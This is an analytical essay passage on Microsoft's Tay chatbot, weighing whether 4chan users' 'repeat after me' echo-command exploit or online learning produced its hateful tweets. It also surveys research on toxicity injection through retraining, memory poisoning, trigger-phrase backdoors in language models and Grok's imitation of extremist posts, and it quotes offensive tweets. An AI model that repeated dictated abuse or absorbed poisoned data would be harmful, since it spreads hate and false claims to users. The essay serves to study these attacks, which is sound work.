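Thomas wrote that the Twitter user who found the echo command "stumbled upon" it. Five minutes later, somebody posted instructions on 4chan's /pol/ board, with an example to prove they worked. The poster used a tripcode, a short code that 4chan generates from a password so that an anonymous user can show that several posts are theirs. Thomas doesn't establish whether the discoverer and the poster knew each other or whether the poster was just watching Tay's replies.

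The best-documented coordination was a post by one person. It gave every reader the same method but didn't tell them what to dictate to Tay or when.

The command also spread beyond 4chan. BuzzFeed News reported that factions on 4chan and 8chan, a similar site with looser rules, were tricking Tay. Neff and Nagy cite a report by Chiel, a technology writer at Fusion, that users of the two sites shared screenshots of private conversations with Tay and explained how to make it repeat offensive statements. Neither account gives times for 8chan, and the published record doesn't show whether its users found Tay independently or followed a link from 4chan in the evening.

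Many people on Twitter abused Tay without help from either forum. BuzzFeed News says the abuse "quickly snowballed" as others noticed that people could get Tay to post almost anything and joined in. One of them was the user who turned to dictation after Tay declined to comment. *What Tay Taught us When the Internet Taught Her Hate Speech* (Segal, 2016), published by the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, described the crowd as a mix of "excited techies, the curious and the haters".

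The evidence best fits a trick that spread among users who were already copying one another. Microsoft's phrase "coordinated attack" reasonably describes the people who read the instructions and used them that evening, since they shared a target and a method, but it doesn't describe the afternoon well. Microsoft's logs may show organisation that outsiders couldn't see, but the company has never published any evidence of it.

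### How the participants chose the evidence

Users on /pol/ competed for laughs and had little reason to post Tay's dull or polite answers, so even genuine screenshots could mislead readers about how often it failed. Suppose users sent Tay 2,000 provocations, got 40 outrageous replies and posted the best 15. Anyone reading the thread would see only failures, although Tay had failed in 2% of attempts.

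Cropped screenshots made this worse. On Twitter, a sceptical reader could at least look for the thread, as Davi Ottenheimer advised. Private chats on Kik had no public thread, so anyone who saw a screenshot of one had to trust whoever posted it.

One set of screenshots did much to shape the popular story. A Twitter user called Gerry posted pictures of Tay's tweets with the comment that it had gone from "humans are super cool" to "full nazi" in under 24 hours. The tweet's ID shows that Gerry posted it at 10:56 pm Pacific time, more than an hour and a half after Tay had gone quiet, so Gerry was looking back over the day and picking a few of some 96,000 tweets to tell a story about it. The Verge embedded the tweet, then added a less memorable warning that dictation made the matter "not quite as straightforward as that".

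Meanwhile Microsoft was deleting the original tweets. The Washington Post reported that the company spent hours on this, and that the Ricky Gervais reply disappeared on Thursday morning while the newspaper was writing about it. Business Insider found that many offensive tweets remained after Microsoft took Tay offline. By the evening of 25 March, a Wikipedia editor who searched the account could find only one mildly off-colour tweet. The editor thought a complete transcript probably didn't exist, since nobody was known to be archiving everyone's deleted tweets.

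Microsoft had good reason to remove abuse from its own account, but the deletions left reporters and researchers dependent on screenshots, many from people who wanted Tay to look as bad as possible. AFP's *Microsoft grounds foul-mouthed teen-speak bot* (2016) noted that the offensive posts were gone but survived as screenshots. DW's *A racist machine* could say only that there had "reportedly" been racist tweets, which Microsoft had quickly deleted. News outlets also relied on each other. Thomas joked that The New York Times had summarised the articles in The Guardian and Business Insider.

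Even a genuine, uncropped screenshot can be hard to place in the timeline. Know Your Meme reproduces Tay's reply denying the Holocaust with the time 10:25 pm on 23 March. Twitter showed times in the viewer's time zone, and the time shown can't be Pacific, because Tay had stopped an hour earlier. A screenshot taken in New York would put the reply two and a half hours after the instructions appeared on /pol/, while one taken in London would put it almost an hour and a half before anyone had found the command.

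Know Your Meme's claim that Tay raised abusive themes with people who hadn't mentioned them has a similar problem. The site illustrates this with an image from 4chan's /pol/ board. At the time, 4chan named image files by when they were uploaded, and this one went up 14 hours after Tay's last tweet. It could be a copy of an earlier picture, but /pol/ users had spent the previous day trying to make Tay appear to share their views.

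### "#JusticeForTay"

Some of Tay's admirers were angrier about Microsoft's changes to the bot than about its tweets. According to Wikipedia, a campaign under the hashtag #JusticeForTay protested Microsoft's editing of Tay's posts. Know Your Meme reports complaints that the changes were censorship and had taken away Tay's ability to learn and evolve. Users on /pol/ drew Tay as a girl in Nazi dress with Microsoft's logo in her ponytail, and these drawings became more popular after the changes.

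The Change.org petition *Freedom for Tay* gathered 10,623 supporters. It said that Tay had "quickly demonstrated her capacity to learn from humans" and argued that restricting what Tay could say denied it freedom of expression. It added that if Tay was sentient, Microsoft was treating it as a slave.

We can't tell how many of the petition's supporters were sincere. Mock-solemn campaigns are a common joke on these forums, and signing one takes little effort. The sincere supporters had seen the same screenshots as everyone else, so the petition is evidence of what the screenshots led people to believe, not of how Tay worked. The Gamergate replies do support the complaint about editing, but Microsoft could have produced them by adding a new scripted rule, whether or not Tay learned from its users.

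People who used the command had less excuse for thinking they had changed Tay's views. The instructions on /pol/ were to have Tay repeat the user's words, so anyone who followed them knew who had written the result. Someone who saw a screenshot of Tay's tweets an hour later might have believed that it had come to hold the views in them. The participant on the Wikipedia talk page writes only "Apparently it worked" and doesn't explain what 4chan's users thought they had done to the bot.

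### Why coordination is not evidence of learning

Another editor on that page had removed a mention of 4chan from the article, arguing that 4chan's users were far too few to affect the bot "in any meaningful way". That might be true if the abuse had to outweigh everything else in Tay's data. It is wrong about the echo command, which let one person make Tay repeat a phrase however many others were being friendly.

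A small group could also have produced thousands of tweets this way. If 50 people each dictated one tweet every two minutes from 4:55 pm until Tay's last tweet, they would have produced more than 6,600, about 7% of Tay's total. This would not have required any change to the system that all users shared.

Even if Microsoft is right that a group of people attacked Tay together, that does not show that Tay learned from them. The MITRE catalogue's entry combines the two claims when it describes a coordinated group exploiting a feedback loop. The forum record supports a loose version of the first claim but contains no evidence of the loop.

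Coordination would have mattered more if Tay had been retraining on the day's conversations, because many accounts repeating one phrase would have given that phrase more weight. A disciplined group could have tested whether Tay was learning by teaching it an unusual phrase and having strangers check whether Tay repeated it to them, but the users of /pol/ had no such plan.

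## What the surviving tweets show

In April 2016, Heinz asked an association of internet researchers whether anyone had saved Tay's tweets (*TayTweets Dataset?*). Stuart Shulman, whose company sold access to old tweets, searched tweets from 23 and 24 March and found about 122,000 that mentioned Tay but none by Tay, because Microsoft had made the account private. That left screenshots and news articles, which Heinz expected to contain "the most inflammatory of the tweets" and only a tiny fraction of the total. A Microsoft spokesperson declined to confirm that any of the tweets were genuine, according to Quartz's *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk*.

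The table sorts the best-documented tweets by how Tay probably produced them. Reporters and trolls picked these tweets because they were bad or strange, so they show what Tay could do but provide very little evidence of how often it did so.

| Tweet | When Tay posted it | Likely route | Confidence in the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls for genocide and praise of Hitler | Mostly unknown; probably after 4:50 pm Pacific | Echo command | High where the request survives, otherwise moderate |
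| Insult to Zoe Quinn | Unknown | Echo command, or a leading question | Low |
| Near-identical replies on Gamergate | 23 March, hour unknown | Scripted rule | High |
| Prepared replies on Eric Garner | Unknown | Scripted rule | High |
| Captions on photographs | Unknown | Scripted rule | Fairly high |
| "It was made up", about the Holocaust | 10:25 pm in an unknown time zone | Retrieval | Moderate |
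| Support for genocide, in answer to a question | Unknown | Retrieval | Moderate |
| Two opposite replies on Caitlyn Jenner | Unknown | Retrieval | Moderate |
| Remark about Taylor Swift | 23 March, hour unknown | Retrieval or generation | Low |
| Ricky Gervais and Hitler | 23 March, possibly before 5 pm Pacific | Retrieval or generation | Moderate |

### Tweets that users dictated

The requests behind some of the worst tweets survive. BuzzFeed News shows a user failing to get an antisemitic remark out of Tay and then dictating one. Business Insider's *Microsoft deletes racist, genocidal tweets from AI chatbot Tay* (2016) printed a tweet calling for genocide and noted that somebody appeared to have asked Tay to repeat it.

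The most quoted tweet is harder to classify as learned or repeated. It blamed George W. Bush for the attacks of 11 September 2001, said Hitler would have done a better job than Barack Obama, whom it insulted in racist terms, and called Donald Trump "the only hope we've got". Inverse's *5 Big Questions About Tay, Microsoft's Failed A.I. Twitter Chatbot* (2016) reports that a user "got Tay to tweet" this, which sounds as if the user dictated it. But Inverse, Business Insider and MIT Technology Review all quote the tweet without the message that came before it.

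The tweet's wording makes it likely that a user dictated it. It makes three separate political claims, while the replies that nobody dictated mostly make one short remark about whatever the user mentioned. It also capitalizes "Hitler" but not "bush" or "donald trump", as if somebody had typed it in a hurry, whereas Tay's replies about Gervais and Jenner put every name in lower case. This isn't proof, because a bot that retrieved a stranger's old tweet would also reproduce the stranger's typing.

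Business Insider wrote that Tay "expressed agreement" with the Fourteen Words, a white-supremacist slogan. Neff and Nagy write that a user asked Tay to repeat the slogan and Tay complied. If both accounts describe the same tweet, a reader who didn't know about the user's request would think Tay had an opinion, when it had followed an instruction.

Neff and Nagy also quote a tweet saying that Hitler was right and that Tay hated Jews. They say several users goaded Tay into it, which could mean that the users dictated the words or that they asked a string of leading questions.

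The insult to Zoe Quinn is the least certain case. Quinn, a game developer whom Gamergate's supporters had harassed since 2014, posted a screenshot overnight of Tay using a sexist slur. The Washington Post says another user had prompted the insult but doesn't print the prompt. That user may have dictated the insult or asked what Tay thought of Quinn. If the user asked, Tay could have drawn its answer from its pre-launch corpus, which could have included some of the large amount of abuse of Quinn on Twitter.

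Quinn wrote that "it only took them hours to ruin this bot for me" after seeing an insult that somebody else had set up. Anyone with the echo command could aim a tweet at a third person in the same way, so the screenshot doesn't show that trolls had taught Tay to hate Quinn, although many people took it as proof.

### Tweets that Microsoft's staff probably wrote

The near-identical Gamergate replies look scripted. One version began "Gamer Gate sux" and went on to say that all genders are equal and deserve fair treatment.

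It is less clear when staff wrote them. The Washington Post suspected that staff stepped in after Tay had seemed to support Gamergate ("i think i do"), but it doesn't print the message Tay was answering. A rule that looks for the word "Gamergate" would miss an abbreviation or a question like "do you support it?", so Tay could have given both answers with the rule in place from the start.

Staff could probably have added a rule that quickly, though. After Microsoft took Tay offline, Inverse sent it direct messages and got immediate replies such as "visiting the engineers for my annual update". Somebody had either prepared these lines for a shutdown or written them within hours. If they were written within hours, staff could have changed Tay's answers for everyone during the day without users teaching it anything.

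The prepared replies about Eric Garner that New America mentions are a simpler case, since nobody has suggested that users supplied them.

Microsoft staff probably wrote the photo captions too. Rivas and colleagues report that Tay captioned a user's picture of Hitler "swag alert", slang for noticing that somebody looks stylish. The phrase would suit almost any selfie, which is what Microsoft had asked people to send. *TayAndYou* also observes that the feature had only a small number of remarks to choose from. Finding "swag alert" on a few ordinary selfies from the same day would all but confirm that the caption was prewritten.

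### Replies that nobody dictated

According to New America, a user asked Tay "Did the Holocaust happen?" and it answered "It was made up." If the user had set up the echo command first, Tay would have repeated the question, so this wasn't dictation unless somebody removed messages from the screenshot. Those four words could be completely innocent as a stored reply to some other question.

The Sociable's *How Microsoft’s AI chatbot ‘Tay’ turned incestuous Nazi accurately reflects our society* reports a second, clearer example. A user asked, "Do you support genocide?" and Tay answered, "I do indeed." When the user asked, "of what race?" Tay replied, "you know me… mexican."

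The Sociable read this as a learned prejudice, and other writers listed it as support for a Mexican genocide. By itself, though, the second answer sounds like a person telling a friend about their own background. A retrieval program that searched for messages like "what race?" could easily have found it. "I do indeed" would answer any question beginning "do you". Neither line was necessarily hostile when somebody first wrote it, and the user's questions turned them into a conversation about killing people. This is only a likely reading, because the source is a small technology site and the screenshot has no timestamp.

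Tay's replies about Caitlyn Jenner answered tweets that contained only Jenner's former name. The Verge quotes one reply calling Jenner "a hero" and "a stunning, beautiful woman", and another saying Jenner "isn't a real woman yet she won woman of the year?" *Glamour* magazine had given her that award in late 2015, and people argued about it on Twitter at the time. The two replies read like opposite sides of that argument, and Microsoft could have collected them months before Tay's launch.

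The Washington Post suggested that users' efforts to influence Tay had confused it. If so, one opinion should have replaced the other, or at least become more frequent, but nobody has published the times of the two replies, which would show which came first. Tay was also inconsistent about feminism, which it called a "cult" and a "cancer" either before or after writing "i love feminism now". The "now" suggests a change of opinion, but Tay could have copied it from somebody else's old tweet.

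Rachel Metz's experience is useful because she was a reporter and wasn't trying to corrupt the bot. Ben Rubin, the founder of the video app Meerkat, had asked Tay to summarise the Wikipedia entry for "inflection point". Metz replied that she doubted Tay could do it, since it had failed to tell her whether it preferred Katy Perry's music to Taylor Swift's. Tay answered them both, "taylor swift rapes us daily."

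In MIT Technology Review, Metz blamed a training set of "a bunch of nasty tweets", without saying whether she meant tweets from before or after the launch. Tay's reply repeated only Swift's name from Metz's message. The rest of the reply could be somebody's crude exaggeration about hearing Swift's songs everywhere, or a phrase Tay put together itself. Trolls could also have supplied it that day, but it is unrelated to the subjects they are known to have pushed.

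### The Ricky Gervais reply

Writers on every side have used Tay's tweet about Ricky Gervais. It came during what The Verge calls an unremarkable conversation with one user, in which Tay had tweeted "new phone who dis?" The user asked, "is Ricky Gervais an atheist?" Tay replied, "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism."

Asked about Ricky Gervais and atheism, Tay replied that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Hitler, the inventor of atheism. Tay's program added Hitler, totalitarianism and the sentence pattern, roughly "A learned B from C, the inventor of D". Russell Thomas, writing on Exploring Possibility Space, thought both the pattern and the words that filled it came from the corpus. The Verge instead took the tweet as a sign that "some of the bad stuff Tay is being told is sinking in".

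The people telling Tay about Hitler were mostly praising him. According to Know Your Meme, users of 4chan's /pol/ board pushed the slogan that Hitler had done nothing wrong. Tay's reply instead cast Hitler as a disreputable teacher, a familiar move in arguments about religion, where people tell atheists that Hitler was one too. Gervais had been having such arguments on Twitter for years, so a collection of public tweets from before the launch would very likely have contained his name close to mentions of atheism and Hitler. A troll who wanted Tay to admire Hitler had no reason to bring up Gervais or atheism.

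The date of the Gervais reply gives a little more evidence. The Verge dates the reply 23 March and Gerry's "full nazi" tweet 24 March. Gerry posted that tweet at 10:56 pm Pacific time on the 23rd, so the dates can't be in Pacific time. If they are in Eastern time, Tay sent the reply before 9 pm Pacific, possibly hours after the discovery of the echo command. If they are in UTC, which was also London time that week, Tay sent it before 5 pm Pacific, at most ten minutes after the discovery, when hardly anybody would have had time to dictate anything.

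The sentence is neat enough that somebody may have written all of it as an absurd joke before 2016, and Tay may just have retrieved it. Neither Thomas nor The Verge considers this third possibility.

Each reading predicts something different in the records:

- If Tay filled in a pattern, there should be other tweets with the same shape and different names, including harmless ones. Thomas offered only an invented example.
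- If Tay retrieved a joke, the sentence should exist in an older tweet, probably one about Gervais.
- If Tay absorbed the idea from users, somebody should have told it earlier that day that Hitler invented atheism, or something close to that. The message should be among the 122,000 mentions that Shulman found, unless it was private or its author deleted it.

The readings can also be combined. Tay might have taken the sentence pattern from its corpus and filled it with Hitler's name because so many people had mentioned him that afternoon. Microsoft could test this by asking the same question to two saved copies of Tay, one from before the launch and one from that evening. It would need to ask each copy thousands of times because Tay's answers varied by chance. If Hitler came up about equally often in both, the users hadn't contributed anything.

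Based on the public evidence, the reply more likely originated before the launch, mainly because it resembles what people had already written about Gervais and not what the trolls were writing to Tay. But it is only one sentence, and nobody has found its source.

### Whether the abuse spread to other users

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016), Tay first repeated what trolls told it, and "before too long" had learned to say such things unprompted. If this is right, unprompted abuse should have been rare before users found the echo command and more common afterwards.

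Nobody has published a count by hour that could test this. The few tweets with usable dates don't fit the order very well. The Gervais reply may have come before the command was in general use, and Metz got her reply on Wednesday but doesn't give the hour. Thomas's view that trolls had not poisoned Tay in the first hours is based on threads and screenshots.

Even a clear increase would be hard to interpret, because the questions were changing too. Suppose Tay gave an offensive answer to one hostile message in 50 and to one ordinary message in 10,000, and that neither figure changed all day. If *h* is the share of messages that are hostile, the overall rate is

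*h* × 1/50 + (1 − *h*) × 1/10,000.

Using invented rates for illustration, Tay would send about seven offensive replies an hour at its average speed if 5% of incoming messages were hostile, and about 48 if 40% were. If the hostile share rose that much in an evening, observers would see about seven times as many offensive replies, even though the program hadn't changed. To find out whether Tay itself had changed, you would have to compare its answers to similar questions at different times.

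The more direct test is whether a phrase that one user dictated later reached somebody who hadn't supplied it. The Future of Life Institute, Ftrain and Know Your Meme don't trace such a phrase, and none of the tweets in the table is an example. The insult to Quinn comes closest, but another user had prompted it.

The style of the undictated tweets is some evidence that Tay was not reusing dictated text. In the four and a half hours between the discovery of the command and its last tweet, Tay would have sent about 27,000 tweets at its average speed. If it had been storing dictated text and reusing it freely, some of its answers to innocent questions should have looked like the dictated tweets, which were long, fluent and full of slurs. The undictated replies that reporters found are shorter, milder or odder. Thomas, for example, thought the Gervais reply was less foul than the rest.

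The weakness in this argument is that reporters who saw a long, vile tweet may have assumed, without checking, that a user had dictated it. The tweets attributed to "repeat after me" could therefore include a phrase that Tay reused.

### How many bad tweets to expect

Tay sent about 96,000 tweets in 16 hours. Even if only one in a thousand had been spontaneously offensive, a rate chosen just to show the scale, there would have been about 96 such tweets.

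About six of those 96 would have come in each hour, including the first. So finding 10 or 20 appalling tweets that nobody dictated doesn't show that Tay had changed since the morning. It doesn't even show that Tay was unusually offensive, unless we know how many tweets people searched to find them. Quartz described most of the tweets that weren't hateful as funny, confusing or off topic, with many requests for selfies and declarations of love. That seems plausible, but it is also a reporter's impression.

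The tweet totals allow a rough guess at how much Microsoft deleted. Tay's account had more than 96,000 tweets on 24 March and gained about 4,200 more during its brief return on 30 March. By the end of April, according to Neff and Nagy, it had approximately 93,000. Twitter subtracts deleted tweets from an account's total, so about 7,000 had been deleted. If these included everything from 30 March, Microsoft had deleted about 3,000 of the original tweets, or 3%. This isn't a count of offensive tweets, because the totals are rounded and Microsoft could have deleted harmless tweets too. But it suggests that Tay posted more offensive tweets than the few dozen examples in the press.

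A proper answer would require people to label a large random sample of tweets. If one tweet in a thousand were offensive, a sample of 1,000 would have a better than one in three chance of containing none. Comparing the hours before and after people discovered the command would take tens of thousands of tweets, along with the messages Tay was answering. Davi Ottenheimer may have had that many, but he published no count.

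### What researchers measured

In *Intelligence analysis of Tay Twitter bot*, Mathur, Stavrakas and Singh (2016) analysed both Tay's tweets and tweets that people had sent it. They sorted the texts into categories, picked out names of people and things, counted words and grouped them into topics. They also used word2vec, which gives each word a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. They used the results to build a "bot intelligence score" for comparing chatbots in general.

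A score like that measures how capable a bot's conversation is, not how often Tay was offensive or whether it got a phrase from a user. The collection behind the score might show those things if it includes times and user names. Somebody could list every phrase that users dictated, remove those already common on Twitter, and look for the rest in Tay's later replies to other people. Mathur and colleagues don't describe such a search.

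Neff and Nagy looked at a sample of Tay's tweets, but they don't say how large it was or what share of it was offensive. The 1,000 tweets they analysed in detail were other people's comments about Tay, so their work is not the systematic study of Tay's own tweets that it is sometimes cited as.

The 122,000 mentions may have been the best missed opportunity. Heinz learned that the set would cost about $100 and thought it less valuable without Tay's side of the conversation, which was reasonable for a study of how Tay changed. But users typed the echo command in their own tweets, so a search for "repeat after me" would have given a minimum count of how often people used it in public. It would also have shown when they started and what they dictated next.

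### The return on 30 March

If users had changed Tay's shared system on 23 March and Microsoft hadn't repaired it, the abuse might have come back when the company accidentally put Tay online again a week later.

When Tay briefly came back online, it joked about smoking cannabis in front of the police, a tweet that Rivas and colleagues list among the results of users' training the week before. It also posted a picture of the actor Jim Carrey at a computer, with a caption calling itself "the lamest piece of technology", according to Know Your Meme. Mostly it posted "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second, to itself and several other accounts, according to Fortune (2016). Know Your Meme counts 4,200 tweets in 15 minutes, nearly three times Tay's average speed on its first day.

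The repeated message was almost certainly a scripted reply to people who wrote to Tay too often, so the loop is not evidence of what Tay had learned. Tay was also addressing itself, so it probably treated each of these tweets as another message from someone writing too fast and answered it with the same line.

The remaining tweets were ordinary replies, and there seem to have been few of them. Suppose there were 20, and that after the events of 23 March each reply had a 1 in 20 chance of being abusive. There would still be a 36% chance of seeing no abuse. Microsoft had also had a week to add filters, delete data or go back to an older copy, and it has never said which version it was testing. The lack of racist tweets that day is therefore only very slight evidence that nothing had persisted.

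The cannabis joke is also weak evidence that Tay learned from its users, because the public data or the comedians' lines used to build Tay could have contained jokes about drugs before any user talked to it.

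## Whether abuse can teach a chatbot within a day

In 2014, the developer Anthony Garvan released a game called "Bot or Not?". It matched each player at random with another player or a bot, and the player had to guess which it was. The bot reused phrases from its earlier conversations with people. According to a 2016 Washington Post article on NDTV, the game went viral on Reddit, and Garvan tried it himself after the excitement had died down. He typed "Hi!" and the bot answered with a racial slur.

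Garvan learned from comments about his game that some users had realized the bot would eventually reuse what they typed. He wrote that "a handful of people" had spammed it with racist messages. He removed the slurs and changed the game to mildly troll anyone who tried to put them back, which fixed at least part of the problem.

This was online learning, because what a few people typed later reached someone who had only said hello. A slur is less distinctive than the penguin sentence, so the reply alone wouldn't prove much. But Garvan had built the bot and knew that it reused people's phrases, whereas nobody outside Microsoft knows whether Tay did. His account doesn't show how quickly his bot learned the slur, though the bot described in the developer's comment that Russell Thomas reproduced took only a day or two to learn from its users.

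The same article offers a useful contrast in Coca-Cola's 2015 campaign, which automatically turned mean tweets into cute pictures made of text. Gawker, a news site, set up a bot to feed it passages from *Mein Kampf*, and Coca-Cola's account republished several of them. The account had learned nothing, although people who saw only its tweets would have seen Coca-Cola quoting Hitler.

### Retraining a chatbot on abusive conversations

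Garvan's bot reused phrases, but changing a model's general behaviour takes more. Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues (2023) measured how much more in *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots*. They studied chatbots that developers periodically retrain on recent conversations with users. Their bots are small and old by today's standards, but each round of training used 60,000 pairs of messages and replies, which is close to the about 96,000 tweets Tay sent.

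Weeks and colleagues used two bots. One was BART, a language model with 140 million parameters (the numerical settings that training adjusts), which they had trained on about 13,000 everyday conversations. The other was a 400-million-parameter version of Facebook's BlenderBot, whose makers had trained it on conversations that showed traits such as empathy and knowledge. Other chatbots played the ordinary users, and an automated abuser joined some of the conversations. The researchers then retrained each bot on the users' side of these conversations and tested it on 1,000 harmless and 1,000 toxic messages, repeating the whole procedure five times.

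The table gives the share of messages that got a toxic reply after retraining, when the abuser was a chatbot built to fit its insults to the conversation.

| Poisoned conversations | BART, harmless messages | BART, toxic messages | BlenderBot, harmless messages | BlenderBot, toxic messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.64% | 0.04% | 0.58% |
| 1% | 0.12% | 9.58% | 0.20% | 4.64% |
| 10% | 3.42% | 37.80% | 2.66% | 24.38% |
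| 30% | 21.98% | 60.52% | 7.60% | 40.06% |

The true rates are probably higher, since the program that labelled the replies missed about a third of toxic text in testing.

Abuse can change a retrained bot's replies to people who took no part in it. At the rate Tay tweeted, even 0.12% of its tweets would have been about seven an hour, enough to supply a newspaper article.

But the bots became abusive mostly towards people who were already abusive. The gap was wider when the abuser used a set of real abusive tweets, which is probably closer to what Tay's trolls sent. With 30% of conversations poisoned this way, the BART bot gave toxic replies to 38.16% of toxic messages but only 1.52% of harmless ones. So if Tay had been retraining, the trolls would have seen most of the effect, and their screenshots would have looked much like those of a bot that had always answered hostile questions badly.

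Weeks and colleagues also retrained their bots on the new conversations alone. If Microsoft had done this with Tay, and half of the day's exchanges were abusive, the share of abuse in the retraining data would have been higher than any in the table. In the earlier illustration, abuse made up half a percent of the combined data, which is less than the 1% row.

Filters worked well against an abuser who made no effort to avoid them. When Weeks and colleagues filtered the BART bot's training data and checked its replies, the worst-case rate of toxic replies fell from 21.98% to zero for harmless messages and from 60.52% to 5.42% for toxic ones. When the abuser reworded its insults to get past such filters, the rates were 1.70% and 18.24%. The filter also had to suit the abuse. Perspective, a widely used detector of toxic comments, caught only 17.3% of it at the recommended setting, so Weeks and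 colleagues used a stricter one. Researchers have continued to work on defences for chatbots that train on toxic data, for example in *Optimus* (2025).

The experiment's main weakness is that chatbots played all the users. Real people might have been more varied or given up sooner. The experiment also can't show that Tay worked this way, although Tay is the paper's real-world example. In their conference slides, Cheruvu, Weeks and colleagues (2023) support the Tay example with two newspaper articles from March 2016.

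### Stored remarks that come back

Users' text can also resurface without any retraining. In *Those Aren't Your Memories, They're Somebody Else's*, Atkins, Zhao and colleagues (2023) planted false statements in the long-term memory of BlenderBot 2, a later version of Facebook's bot. A separate program checks whether each message contains anything worth remembering and, if so, stores a short summary. Before replying, the bot retrieves the five most relevant memories and uses them along with the recent conversation.

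The bot's makers wanted it to remember personal details such as a favourite flavour of ice cream. It therefore stored only 5% of some 7,000 statements about COVID-19 from tweets and headlines, but 93% when each came with a personal remark. Atkins and colleagues then paired each of 15 false claims with each of 10 personal remarks, and the bot stored the false claim in 114 of the 150 cases.

The researchers repeated each false claim to the bot several times, held a long, unrelated conversation with it, and then asked it about the subject of the claim. When the bot relied on its memory instead of searching the internet, 59.4% of its answers contained the false claim, compared with 13.3% when nobody had planted it. A single passing remark might have had less effect.

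The wording of the question mattered a lot. After being told that Area 51, an American military base, contained aliens, the bot repeated the false claim 84% of the time when asked what Area 51 contained, but only 4% of the time when asked directly whether it contained aliens. This makes it harder to test whether a bot has absorbed a claim, because the obvious question can be the least likely to reveal it.

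Storage like this is fast enough to fit the popular story about Tay, because the bot can use a new memory later in the same conversation. But BlenderBot 2 kept each memory for one user, and its parameters did not change. Atkins and colleagues warned that the danger would be greater if many users shared a memory. Tay's user profiles could have failed in the same way.

The problem has continued since BlenderBot. *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (2026) introduces a test of whether ordinary conversations, with no attacker, can corrupt what a personalised AI agent stores about its user.

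### How little poisoned text is enough

Recent experiments weaken one objection to the idea that Tay was retrained on abuse. The objection, which seemed stronger in 2016, is that a day's tweets would have been a tiny part of Tay's data.

The best-known study is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), by a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch, adding a fixed number of documents meant to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the prompt contained a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016%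 of the training text. The team found the same pattern when they fine-tuned models that were already trained, where the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data.

Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes. That is very roughly 12,000 tweets of the length Twitter allowed in 2016, and people were sending Tay something like 100 messages a minute. This doesn't show that 12,000 tweets could have trained Tay to produce Nazi replies. A trigger phrase hardly ever occurs in ordinary text, so nothing else in the data teaches the model to respond to it differently. But Twitter users had been writing about Hitler and feminism for years, and a model trained on their tweets would have had many other replies to learn from.

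The effect may not last, either. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar planted behaviour, but they didn't test whether such behaviour survives the training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested this for a more complicated behaviour. When at most 0.01% of the training data was poisoned, the trigger worked on no more than 1.4% of prompts after the full course of training.

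*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) is closer to Tay's case, because it concerns how posts in public discussions can change what a model favours without a trigger phrase. Its smallest model originally preferred the answer that the posts promoted 55.3% of the time. This rose to 58.3% with 0.001% of the training text poisoned, and to 73.9% with 0.1%. Larger models shifted too, but they kept less of the change after the researchers trained them to follow instructions. The posts were in the training data before anyone could talk to the model, so the result supports Stephen Merity's view of Tay at least as well as the idea that Tay learned on the day.

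Users can also change a model after its release. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, showed that one ordinary user could get false claims into a model for everybody by rating its answers, if the company later trained on those ratings. A few hundred interactions were enough for models with about 7 billion parameters. But the change reaches other people only when the company retrains, which companies do periodically rather than after each rating. Ratings are also scarce. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports that people gave a "love" reaction to about 0.1% of messages from Meta's chatbot. At that rate, Tay's day on Twitter would have produced about 96 such reactions. Meta's researchers also used a separate model to penalise harmful answers during training, so popularity alone did not decide what the chatbot learned.

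Some current systems learn during a conversation. In *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026) found that this learning raised the rate of unsafe replies by an average of 13 percentage points beyond the effect of the messages themselves, though the systems discarded the changes when the session ended.

These experiments are limited evidence about a 2016 system, because their language models use the transformer, which researchers introduced in 2017. Souly and colleagues note that larger models can learn from fewer examples, so a small network of Tay's time would probably have needed more. Tay probably retrieved its replies, in which case the amount of poisoned text hardly matters, because a single stored line is enough to cause offence. The experiments show that a day's abuse could have been enough to alter a model on some narrow point, but they give no reason to think that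 Microsoft trained Tay on that abuse the same day.

### How xAI explained Grok's antisemitic posts

In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The episode clearly resembled Tay's, but xAI eventually gave a much more specific explanation than Microsoft had.

xAI's first statement about Grok's posts was vague. On 8 July, the day of the posts, it said that X's millions of users helped it to "update the model where training could be improved", according to CBS News. Readers could easily have taken this to mean that training was the cause. The next day, Musk blamed users' instructions, writing that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

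Within a few days xAI had published a fuller account. KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes xAI as saying that the root cause was an update to code "upstream" of the bot, "independent of the underlying language model". According to a copy on a Dutch website, *Groks instructies*, old code had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* explains that Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot reads before every conversation, had come to include an outdated instruction that led Grok to mirror the tone and context of the posts it was answering.

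xAI therefore blamed changed instructions and imitation of users' posts, not retraining. In the notation used for Tay, the company had changed *S*, the part that all users share, and users had supplied *c*, the conversation context. Extremists could affect Grok's replies in their own threads, but on this account they didn't teach it anything that it carried elsewhere.

xAI also gave times. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the update went live at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July. It was active for 16 hours, coincidentally about as long as Tay was online, so it should have ended at about 3 pm the next day. Anyone with an archive of Grok's posts can check whether the behaviour started and stopped at those times. xAI said that it had removed the old code and would publish the new system prompt, which outsiders could also inspect.

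In his apology for Tay, Peter Lee did not say whether users' tweets altered its replies to other people. One sentence on this would have prevented most of the later disagreement.

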